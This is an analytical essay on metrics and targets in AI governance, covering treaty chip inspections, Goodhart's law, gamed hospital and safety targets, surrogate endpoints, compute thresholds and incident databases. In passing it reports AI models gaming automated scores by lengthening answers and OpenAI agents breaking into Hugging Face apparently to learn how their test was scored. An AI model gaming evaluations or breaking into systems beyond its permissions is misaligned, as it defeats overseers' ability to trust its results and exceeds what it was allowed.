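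The number of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a poor measure of compliance. Meta did not violate the AI Act by refusing to sign, because it must still obey the Act but may do so in its own way. A company that signs can still break the code. The main evidence is in the reports that companies send to the Commission's AI Office, and the code requires them to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine these developers under the Act before August 2026. There appears to be no public compliance rate for the code.

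### What inspectors could count under an AI treaty

A treaty on advanced AI could be easier to check than these promises, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows how this might work. The draft would ban superintelligence and create an international agency to enforce the ban. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

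The agency would monitor data centres, chips and training runs. Governments would declare every data centre with more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips at 2025 prices and open it to inspectors. They would register the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. The agency would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and would treat broken chips as working until it had certified their destruction. The largest training runs would be illegal, medium-sized ones would need approval before they began, and small ones would need no approval.

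Inspectors could check what declared chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power consumption or repeating some of the computations that operators reported running. They could then calculate compliance rates, such as the share of registered chips found on site or the share of registers that arrived on time.

The most useful calculation would compare the number of chips inspectors have accounted for with the number factories have made. Suppose factories have made 1 million AI chips, and the agency has certified the destruction of 20,000 and found 930,000 at declared sites. That accounts for 95 per cent, which beats the target, but 50,000 chips are missing. Some might be in clusters small enough to be legal, but the rest could be enough for several secret projects if each needed a few thousand.

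Most of those chips would date from before the treaty, when nobody was tracking them for this purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would rely on sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find existing chips. The first count would therefore be an estimate, and its error might be larger than the number of chips a violator needed.

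Inspectors would miss some activities even if every government cooperated. Small clusters and small training runs would be legal and unmonitored. The draft also bans certain kinds of research, and inspectors would check for it by interviewing scientists and placing auditors in some organisations. They could count the interviews but not any research done in secret, so they could not calculate a compliance rate for this ban.

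Inspectors who suspected a hidden site would need a majority of a 15-member council to approve an inspection, and could carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. The results would show whether the suspicions were justified, but not how many hidden sites existed.

The treaty could also become less effective even if every country complied. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. As methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same computation, so a limit that was safe when governments signed the treaty might be too high a few years later, as the whaling quotas were. Both proposals would let officials lower the limit, but officials would have to notice the danger in time. Scher and colleagues think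 their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

False alarms would matter more under the draft treaty than under most others because, as a last resort, it allows a member to sabotage or attack another country's AI facilities if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. If 190 countries complied fully and the agency wrongly accused 2 per cent of them, about four countries could face the threat of sabotage or attack.

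### What 90 per cent could mean in 2026

A target of more than 90 per cent works best when compliance is visible and the duty applies to a known list of parties. The duty to publish a framework under SB 53 is a good candidate, but the law covers only a small number of companies. If it covers ten or fewer, a single failure would miss the target, so it would be simpler to set the target at 100 per cent.

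New York has enough employers for a compliance percentage to be useful, but the city would first need to know how many of them the law covers. It could require every employer above a certain size to report each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law does not apply, to explain why. Inspectors could then check a random sample of covered employers, including some that claim to be exempt.

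By the same reasoning as the rule of three, inspectors who found no violations in a random sample of 29 employers could be 95 per cent confident that compliance was above 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. If they found one violation, they would need a sample of at least 46. The city found one among 32 companies, so it could not have claimed with that confidence to have met the target, even if its inspectors had missed nothing and had chosen the companies at random.

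Ninety per cent compliance would be far too low for a treaty against superintelligence, as it would be for the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments could instead require inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre of a given size within three months. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections in a similar way, with goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

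Governments could test an AI inspectorate by setting up harmless hidden sites and recording how many it found. The New York auditors did something similar when they called the city's hotline with their own complaints. Because they knew how many calls they had made, they could measure how many the city had missed.

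## What happens when people are judged by the number?

Promising 90 per cent compliance would give New York a reason not to improve its inspections. Any target can create this kind of problem, because people who gain or lose by a number often find it easier to change the number than what it measures.

### Two laws from the 1970s

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed the problem in monetary policy. Central banks set targets for the money supply because it seemed to have stable relationships with the rest of the economy. Those relationships then broke down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that an observed pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called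 this "Goodhart's Law" as a "humorous, throwaway line", and people still use the name.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s from his work on social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

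When some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that officers solve, the number became less accurate and the justice system got worse. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence if he confessed to a long list of other burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. Counting the confessions accurately would not have fixed the harm these deals did to the justice system.

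### Four ways a target can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each case, someone chooses a proxy for a goal and then pursues the proxy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. A score on any proxy depends partly on luck, so whoever has the best score was probably lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person is rarely the best player. If a fund rewarded the countries whose disaster deaths had fallen most since 2005–2014, Myanmar would do very well whether or not its people are safer now, because Cyclone Nargis raised its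 death toll for that period in 2008.

Luck does more damage when it can be more extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure is the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing higher scores still helps, but the goal improves by less than the score. But if the errors follow a power law with more extreme values than the goal has, a higher score tends to go with a worse result among the highest scores. Luck in disaster deaths has this kind of distribution, so a prize for the largest fall in deaths could easily go to a country that had done nothing to cause the fall.

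Extremal failure happens when people push a proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Fewer wars usually mean fewer deaths. But a government could try to reach zero wars by building an AI system that automatically answers any attack with nuclear weapons. The threat might prevent several small wars, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war that killed more people than all the small wars would have. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply instead of gradually.

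In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models that learn from automated scores, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring program may learn to reward length. The AI model then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a competent civil service may both file its treaty reports on time and keep the treaty's more important rules. If another government hires consultants to file its reports on time, its compliance rate will rise, but its conduct may not change.

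In adversarial failure, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, such as a government that moves banned weapons to sites inspectors don't visit. AI systems can do this too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this kind of failure because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, but it warned that stronger models might be capable of them. Four years later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

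Only the adversarial kind involves cheating, so a target can fail even if every official is honest.

### Death limits in China

The closest precedent for a target on disaster deaths comes from China. Under the "death ceiling" programme, which began in 2004, each province had yearly ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded them. In a 2017 study, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings. In every category, they found many totals just below the ceiling and far fewer just above it.

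A cluster of reports just below the limit is suspicious because accidents depend so much on chance. A province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths should be about as likely to finish the year with 1,005 as with 995. If 30 reports over several years fall within 1 per cent below the limit and only three fall within 1 per cent above it, chance is a very poor explanation. Extra road patrols in December might account for part of the gap, but officials can control their paperwork much more precisely than they can control accidents.

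The programme may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. An official who feared for his promotion had reason both to close a dangerous mine and to suppress a report of deaths, and we can't tell from reported deaths alone which he did.

Local officials can hide many of the deaths in a disaster, as they did after a flood in China's Henan province. Torrential rain in July 2021 left 398 people dead or missing, about 380 of them in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. A national inquiry found that the city's authorities had not reported casualties daily, as the rules required, and had deliberately withheld up to 139 cases, more than a third of the final toll, according to China's State Council. Bloomberg News' *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood* reports that the inquiry began after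 the toll jumped from 99 to 302 in three days and residents started asking questions.

The State Council's summary does not mention a numerical limit, so the case is only indirect evidence about targets. But officials faced blame for the deaths, and a target would add to that pressure. The inquiry was possible only because the national government could investigate a city, and the UN has no such power over the national governments that supply its disaster statistics.

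### Hospital targets in England

The best evidence on what targets achieve and how people game them comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. It published the ratings, and managers of organisations that did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

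Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings or punish managers in this way. They are a useful comparison because the four health services were otherwise very similar, according to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* (2014).

| Target in England | Reported improvement | Gaming that investigators or doctors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share staying longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004 | Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside, or cancelled operations during the period of the count |
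| Ambulances reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but the worst reached nearly 70 per cent in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" some of their response times |
| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003, against 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of the 41 organisations they checked |

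The false ambulance times were visible in the data. Normally, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. But in some services, many calls were recorded at just under eight minutes and very few at between eight and nine. Services also had a lot of freedom to decide which emergencies counted as life-threatening. The share of calls they put in this category ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

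Some of the gaming harmed patients. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The waiting-time figure was accurate, but the hospital's care got worse, as in the second part of Campbell's law.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. That was up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they presumably did so in both years. Hospitals therefore seem to have overstated their performance, but also to have improved it.

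In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their targets. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could know how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. But in a passage that LSE quotes, the health writer Nicholas Timmins writes that there is "no doubt" that the approach worked, because waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

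Timmins is probably right about waiting times. Almost none of the waiting patients in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 to 22 per cent in the other three countries. Deliberate misreporting at three of 41 organisations seems too little to explain that difference. But shorter waits do not necessarily mean better treatment. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

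### When the counting body has something to lose

The English hospitals supplied much of the data used to judge them. An independent body could do the counting instead, but it may have its own interests. For example, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a lot about their rank, and the Bank depended on those governments for money.

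In October 2017, a draft of the World Bank's next *Doing Business* report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened next, based on interviews and about 80,000 documents.

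Staff first tried adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's leadership rejected this for political reasons. They then considered using only the better of the two Chinese cities in the data, but applying the same rule to other countries would have raised their scores too. Finally, they looked for data points open to some "reasonable question" and changed three. This raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

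At least one of the changes was easy to defend because experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law, but staff looked for such disagreements only because they wanted China to rank higher. For the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the kingdom would overtake Jordan as the most improved country, after a colleague had checked Jordan's data and found them correct.

Machen and colleagues report that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, became directly involved in efforts to improve China's rank. She rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board later decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The World Bank (2021) ended the report the day after it received the findings.

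An organization that counts progress toward a target can also cause problems when it revises its numbers for good reasons. In 2000 the UN adopted a goal to halve the proportion of people in developing countries who were undernourished between 1990 and 2015. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, did the counting. In 2009 it announced that more than a billion people were hungry.

Three years later, FAO's *The state of food insecurity in the world 2012* (2012) used a new method and put the number at about 870 million. FAO also applied the method to every year since 1990, and The Hindu reported that this changed the estimated trend in hunger from rising to steadily falling. FAO said the halving goal was now "within reach" if governments reversed a recent slowdown.

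None of this is evidence that FAO changed its method to make the goal look achievable. FAO was right to recalculate the baseline, because the comparison would otherwise have been meaningless. Devex's *Is the world closer to ending hunger?* reports that FAO warned against comparing the new figures with those it published in earlier years.

But the result depended on choices that few people outside the agency could judge. In an analysis published by AGTER, a land and natural resources association, Frédéric Dévé used the annexes of FAO's own report to argue that the true number could be between 1.5 and 2.5 billion. An agency that changes its method partway through could keep publishing the old series for a few years, so that readers could see how much of the progress came from the change.

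The goal had also become easier. At a summit in 1996, governments had promised to halve the number of hungry people, but the goal was now to halve their share of the population. If the population grows by a third, halving the share reduces the number by only a third.

### Does aiming for zero backfire?

Zero targets have critics, especially in the building industry, where many large British companies have adopted slogans such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero". Sherratt (2014) observes in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* that these programmes may inspire some workers, but others may lose interest because they think zero is impossible in such dangerous work.

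Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, used four years of official accident data to test whether zero policies were associated with fewer serious accidents. They found that workers on sites with a zero policy were slightly more likely to die or suffer a serious injury. They suggested that zero policies might discourage people from learning and trying new approaches, but urged caution about the result.

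Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm* (2020), a critique by a firm that investigates industrial accidents, gives the study's main figures:

| | Companies | Deaths | Serious injuries | Deaths and serious injuries per £1 billion of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a zero policy | 9 | 4 | 214 | 7 |
| Without one | 11 | 0 | 135 | 6 |

The difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the rounded rates gives a 95 per cent range from 6 per cent fewer accidents with a zero policy to about 45 per cent more. The four deaths are also weak evidence. The rates imply companies with a zero policy had about 58 per cent of the total turnover. If the risk of death per pound of turnover was the same at all companies, all four deaths would happen at those with a zero policy about 11 per cent of the time (0.58⁴).

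Neucom objects mainly to how the study grouped the companies. Sherratt and Dainty relied on company websites, which show what a company advertises but not what happens on its construction sites. Neucom argues that three of the four deaths occurred at one company, Laing O'Rourke, that had a zero policy on paper but probably didn't practise it on many sites. Moving that company to the other group would leave one death among companies with a zero policy and three among those without.

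The point about websites is good, but the proposed correction is circular, because Neucom uses the company's safety failures as evidence that it had no real zero policy. If researchers treated every company with serious failures this way, zero policies would look successful by definition. Neucom also isn't neutral, since it considers a commitment to zero the only acceptable approach. The study therefore doesn't establish whether zero policies make building sites safer or more dangerous.

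Sweden's road safety policy, Vision Zero, is a more encouraging example. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, calls its success notable. Sweden has never had a year without road deaths, but it used zero as a long-term aim and set interim targets for reducing deaths, so officials did not fail as soon as one person died. It also gave much of the responsibility for safety to the people who design roads, who, for example, separated oncoming traffic with barriers.

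### What the three candidates would reward

A target of no wars caused by AI would reward governments for leaving AI out of their explanations of how wars started. They would control most of the evidence, and in almost any war they could truthfully point to a human who gave the order. They could also insist on a "more likely than not" standard of proof, which can leave the count at zero even if AI has caused some of the wars.

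Governments might also keep fewer records of what their AI systems recommend, because it would be harder to prove that AI caused a war without them. That would help governments meet the target, but engineers need those records to find out why a system raised a false alarm, so future wars would be harder to prevent. A target of zero also allows no partial success, so after the first war that everyone attributed to AI, governments would get no reward for preventing a second.

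A target for disaster deaths rewards narrow counting. Suppose a country had 1,000 disaster deaths in its baseline year, of which 600 were direct and 400 came later from causes such as power cuts. To halve the total, it has to reach 500. If officials stop counting the later deaths, they only need to cut direct deaths from 600 to 500, or by 17 per cent. Many death tolls are unintentionally too low, so deliberate undercounting would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference in method.

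Officials may also hold back if this year's result determines next year's target. According to Bevan and Hood, Soviet factory managers had a saying that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125 per cent, because a very good year would lead to a harder plan. Fisman and Wang looked for similar behaviour in China, where provinces could have reported extra deaths to get a higher ceiling the next year, but found no evidence of it. Over-reporting was presumably too risky for officials whose promotion depended on staying under the current ceiling.

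A compliance target rewards governments for agreeing to treaties that require little and for not looking hard for violations. Suppose 20 per cent of companies break a rule. Inspectors who find every violator will report 80 per cent compliance. If a budget cut leaves them finding only 40 per cent of violators, they will report 92 per cent, and the government will meet its target by spending less on inspections. Companies that write their own safety rules, as California's SB 53 requires, can similarly raise their compliance rate by promising less.

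### In defence of targets

The English results are hard to dismiss, and they came from a system that did little to prevent cheating, a gap that Bevan and Hood called the "audit hole". Ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look for false ones, so Bevan and Hood compared the government to Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to ignore an order.

They wanted to keep targets but add an independent office to check the data, more in-person visits, and some randomness in what inspectors measure and when. Drivers, for example, may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working. Hospitals that don't know which week inspectors will measure can't cancel operations just for that week.

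More frequent checks can also make modest penalties effective. Suppose a manager would earn a £10,000 bonus by filing a false report, and auditors have a one-in-ten chance of detecting a false report. A manager who is caught loses the bonus and pays a penalty. Lying is profitable on average unless that penalty is more than £90,000. If auditors detect half of all false reports, any penalty above £10,000 is enough.

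False numbers also often leave traces that auditors can use. The ambulance times bunched just under eight minutes, and the Chinese death reports bunched just under their ceilings. In both cases, researchers could see that something was wrong without knowing which individual reports were false. This method needs many reports, so it would not work on a count of wars caused by AI that stood at zero or one.

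Having no target distorts effort too, because people whose results nobody measures still respond to pressure from budgets, headlines and whoever complains the loudest. English ambulance services had had the same eight-minute standard since 1996, but before it affected their star ratings, some met it for only 40 per cent of the most urgent calls. Long waits for hospital treatment had been a problem for 40 years.

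Important failures can also continue when they don't affect anyone's rating. In the 1990s, very high numbers of children died after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. Staff were distressed about the deaths and did not try to hide them. Bevan and Hood point out that the later star ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because such deaths counted for little or nothing. In AI governance, the numbers of laws, summit signatories and published frameworks already work as unofficial targets, since governments and companies get credit for them whether or not anyone is safer.

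Whether the critics or the defenders of targets are right seems to depend on who can contradict a false number. Thousands of patients knew how long they had waited, and managers could reduce the waits by hiring staff or using beds better. In contrast, China's rank in *Doing Business* depended on how a few experts interpreted its laws, and a small group could change it in a few days without outsiders noticing.

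A judgment about AI's part in starting a war would be much more like China's rank, because the evidence would be secret and the verdict would depend on interpretation. Whether an AI company has published its safety framework is more like a waiting time, since anyone can check whether it is online. But a target that covers only publication leaves out what the framework requires, just as the hospital's target for new eye patients left out their follow-up appointments.

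The timing of audits also matters. Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers can learn to cheat when they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If auditors arrive only after several years of false reports, many managers who started out honest may already have lost their jobs or started cheating.

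## When can a proxy stand in for an outcome that is rare or slow?

Auditors can check whether a number is accurate, but an accurate number can still be a poor guide to the outcome people want. Officials in AI governance have to rely on proxies because, at the rate assumed earlier, AI would cause a war once in 19 years, and they need to know much sooner whether their rules are working. Medical researchers have long tested whether proxies are reliable, and one of their best-known lessons came from a trial in which the treatment killed people.

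### The heart drugs

A medical trial that measures deaths can take many years. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint instead, a result that appears sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The patients had already responded to a drug in a preliminary stage, so there was little doubt that the drugs suppressed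 the extra beats.

The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat, the kind of death doctors had expected the drugs to prevent.

This can happen even though patients with more extra beats do die more often, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 600 of 1,000 untreated patients have many extra beats and 400 have few. Two drugs each reduce the number with many extra beats to 100, but one also damages the heart in another way, adding 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

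| | Patients with many extra beats | Patients with few | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 600, of whom 5% die | 400, of whom 2% die | 38 |
| Drug that only suppresses the beats | 100, of whom 5% die | 900, of whom 2% die | 23 |
| Drug that also damages the heart | 100, of whom 10% die | 900, of whom 7% die | 73 |

A researcher who counted only heartbeats could not tell the two drugs apart, although one prevents 15 deaths and the other causes 35.

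### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions a surrogate must meet to avoid this mistake. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists four. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. Finally, once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing whether that patient had the treatment must not help us predict the outcome, which means the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate.

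The harmful drug in the table fails the last condition. Among patients with few extra beats, 7 per cent of those taking it die, compared with 2 per cent of those taking nothing. The harmless drug meets the condition, because 2 per cent of these patients die whether or not they take it. A surrogate that works for one treatment can therefore be dangerous to rely on for another.

Few surrogates could ever meet the criteria in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, which is guidance for medical researchers, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. Meeting them doesn't prove causation either, because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate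 endpoints in drug development process* points out, something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Researchers now often compare many trials instead, to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. AI governance doesn't have the large collection of finished trials this requires. But it is still useful to apply Prentice's last condition to any proxy, by asking whether the policy could change the outcome without changing the proxy, or vice versa.

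### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem with policies whose effects take years to appear. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining many short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which they called a surrogate index. Researchers use older records that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome to work out how the measures predict the outcome. They then run an experiment, collect only the short-term measures, and use the older relationship to predict the long-term effect.

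Suppose a health ministry picks half its hospitals at random for audits of their diagnostic AI, and wants to know how many deaths the audits will prevent over five years. In older records, each extra serious error per 1,000 scans is associated with 0.4 more deaths per hospital, and each extra day staff take to correct an error with 0.1 more. Three months later, the audited hospitals have two fewer serious errors per 1,000 scans than the unaudited ones and correct errors three days sooner. The index predicts 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1 fewer deaths per hospital.

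*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such a prediction:

- **The two groups must be comparable at the start.** Random choice takes care of this.
- **The short-term measures must capture the whole effect.** This is Prentice's last condition again. It would fail if nervous doctors stopped using the AI on difficult scans and missed more tumours.
- **The old relationship must still hold.** It would fail if the older records came from systems whose errors were obvious, while the new system's errors are hard to spot.

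Hidden differences in the older records can also make the index misleading. Well-run hospitals may have both fewer AI errors and fewer deaths, and the index would then overstate how much a low error rate reduces deaths, because some of the reduction comes from good management. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such factors leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects.

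The method can work well when its assumptions roughly hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with the revenue a company earned over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on the real outcome. Using early revenue alone to choose which customers to target, without the prediction step, did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

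Not every estimate called a "surrogate index" has this quality, however. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which looks at how companies use such methods, found that people also use the term for much cruder estimates, such as a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

A surrogate index also needs past cases in which the outcome happened, so it is much better suited to slow outcomes than to unprecedented ones. Hospital deaths, for example, are slow to respond to a policy, but records of them exist. There are no agreed past cases of wars caused by AI, so nobody can estimate how much a false alarm or a faster targeting system increases the number of such wars.

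### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index, a well-known governance proxy, could be checked against a real outcome almost immediately. It scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics and came out in October 2019, about when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The United States had the highest score and went on to report more COVID deaths than any other country.

Early tests were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It was also in the wrong direction, with higher scores going with slightly more deaths. A second preparedness measure did no better, even though its correlation with the index was 0.82, which shows that two proxies can agree closely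 without either tracking the outcome.

The result changed with the date. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among major EU countries and the United Kingdom, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates (−0.55).

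Differences in age and in death counting also distorted the early comparisons. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they have older populations, and COVID mostly killed old people. These countries also tend to count deaths better. The next table shows both effects with invented death rates.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 5% |
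| Deaths per 100,000 people over 65 | 400 | 800 |
| Deaths per 100,000 younger people | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths per 100,000 overall | 88 | 59 |
| Share of deaths reported | 100% | 50% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 88 | about 30 |

The well-prepared country halves the risk at every age but reports about three times as many deaths per head.

Researchers who corrected for these problems reached a different conclusion. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear relationship between the index and reported cases. But when it used estimates of all infections, including unreported ones, each 10 per cent increase in a country's score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 21.4). The relationship with deaths also changed direction after correction. In 2023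 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues compared excess deaths, adjusted for age structure, and found fewer in better-prepared countries. Some of the team had helped to create the index, which is a reason for some caution.

The index was therefore probably a better proxy than it first seemed, but still a modest one. Even with Goldschmidt's correlation of −0.55, the scores account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in death rates between those countries (0.55²). None of these studies shows that raising a country's score would save lives, because governments that prepare well differ in many other ways.

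Anyone testing an AI governance index could also reach almost any verdict through their choice of date, countries and death count, so they should make those choices before the results are in.

### Compute thresholds and safety indexes

The most common numerical proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", while California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

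Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. But compute fails Prentice's last condition. A rule that made developers add better safeguards could reduce harm without changing compute. A cap would reduce compute, but developers might reach the same abilities with better methods or by letting models reason for longer when they answer. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations to train today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the American thresholds.

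Compute thresholds are easier to defend as a way to choose which developers to inspect than as a measure of safety. If a threshold includes some harmless models, their developers have to do some paperwork, and officials can update the threshold. The number of models above or below it would be very weak evidence of whether people are safer.

Company safety indexes cover more of what matters. They can include work on dangers that have not yet caused harm, which no count of outcomes can do. The best-known index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In its July 2025 edition, experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

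No index of this kind has been through a test like the pandemic, and such a test would be hard to arrange. With only seven companies, a correlation between grades and harm would have to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The largest companies would probably have the most incidents because they have the most users, much as countries with old populations had the most COVID deaths.

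A company can score well for conduct and still have bad outcomes. OpenAI had the best score of 16 companies for keeping its White House promises, and the next year its agents broke into Hugging Face. One case isn't enough to judge whether the scores are useful, but it is a reason to treat them as measures of effort until someone has compared them with outcomes.

### Two ways of counting incidents

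AI incident counts are closer to outcomes because most records describe harm that has allegedly happened. The two best-known public sources collect these records very differently.

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that AI researcher Sean McGregor began in 2018. People send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors decide whether each one describes an incident, which can be a near miss. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what those people read.

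The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate entry, so a harmful event that leads to a lawsuit a year later can count twice.

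Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) produced a third total in *Whose Risks Count?* by merging these two sources with another database, removing duplicates, and screening the OECD's entries for actual harm.

| Source | Latest total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,618 record numbers by the end of July 2026 | Alleged harms and near misses that editors accepted |
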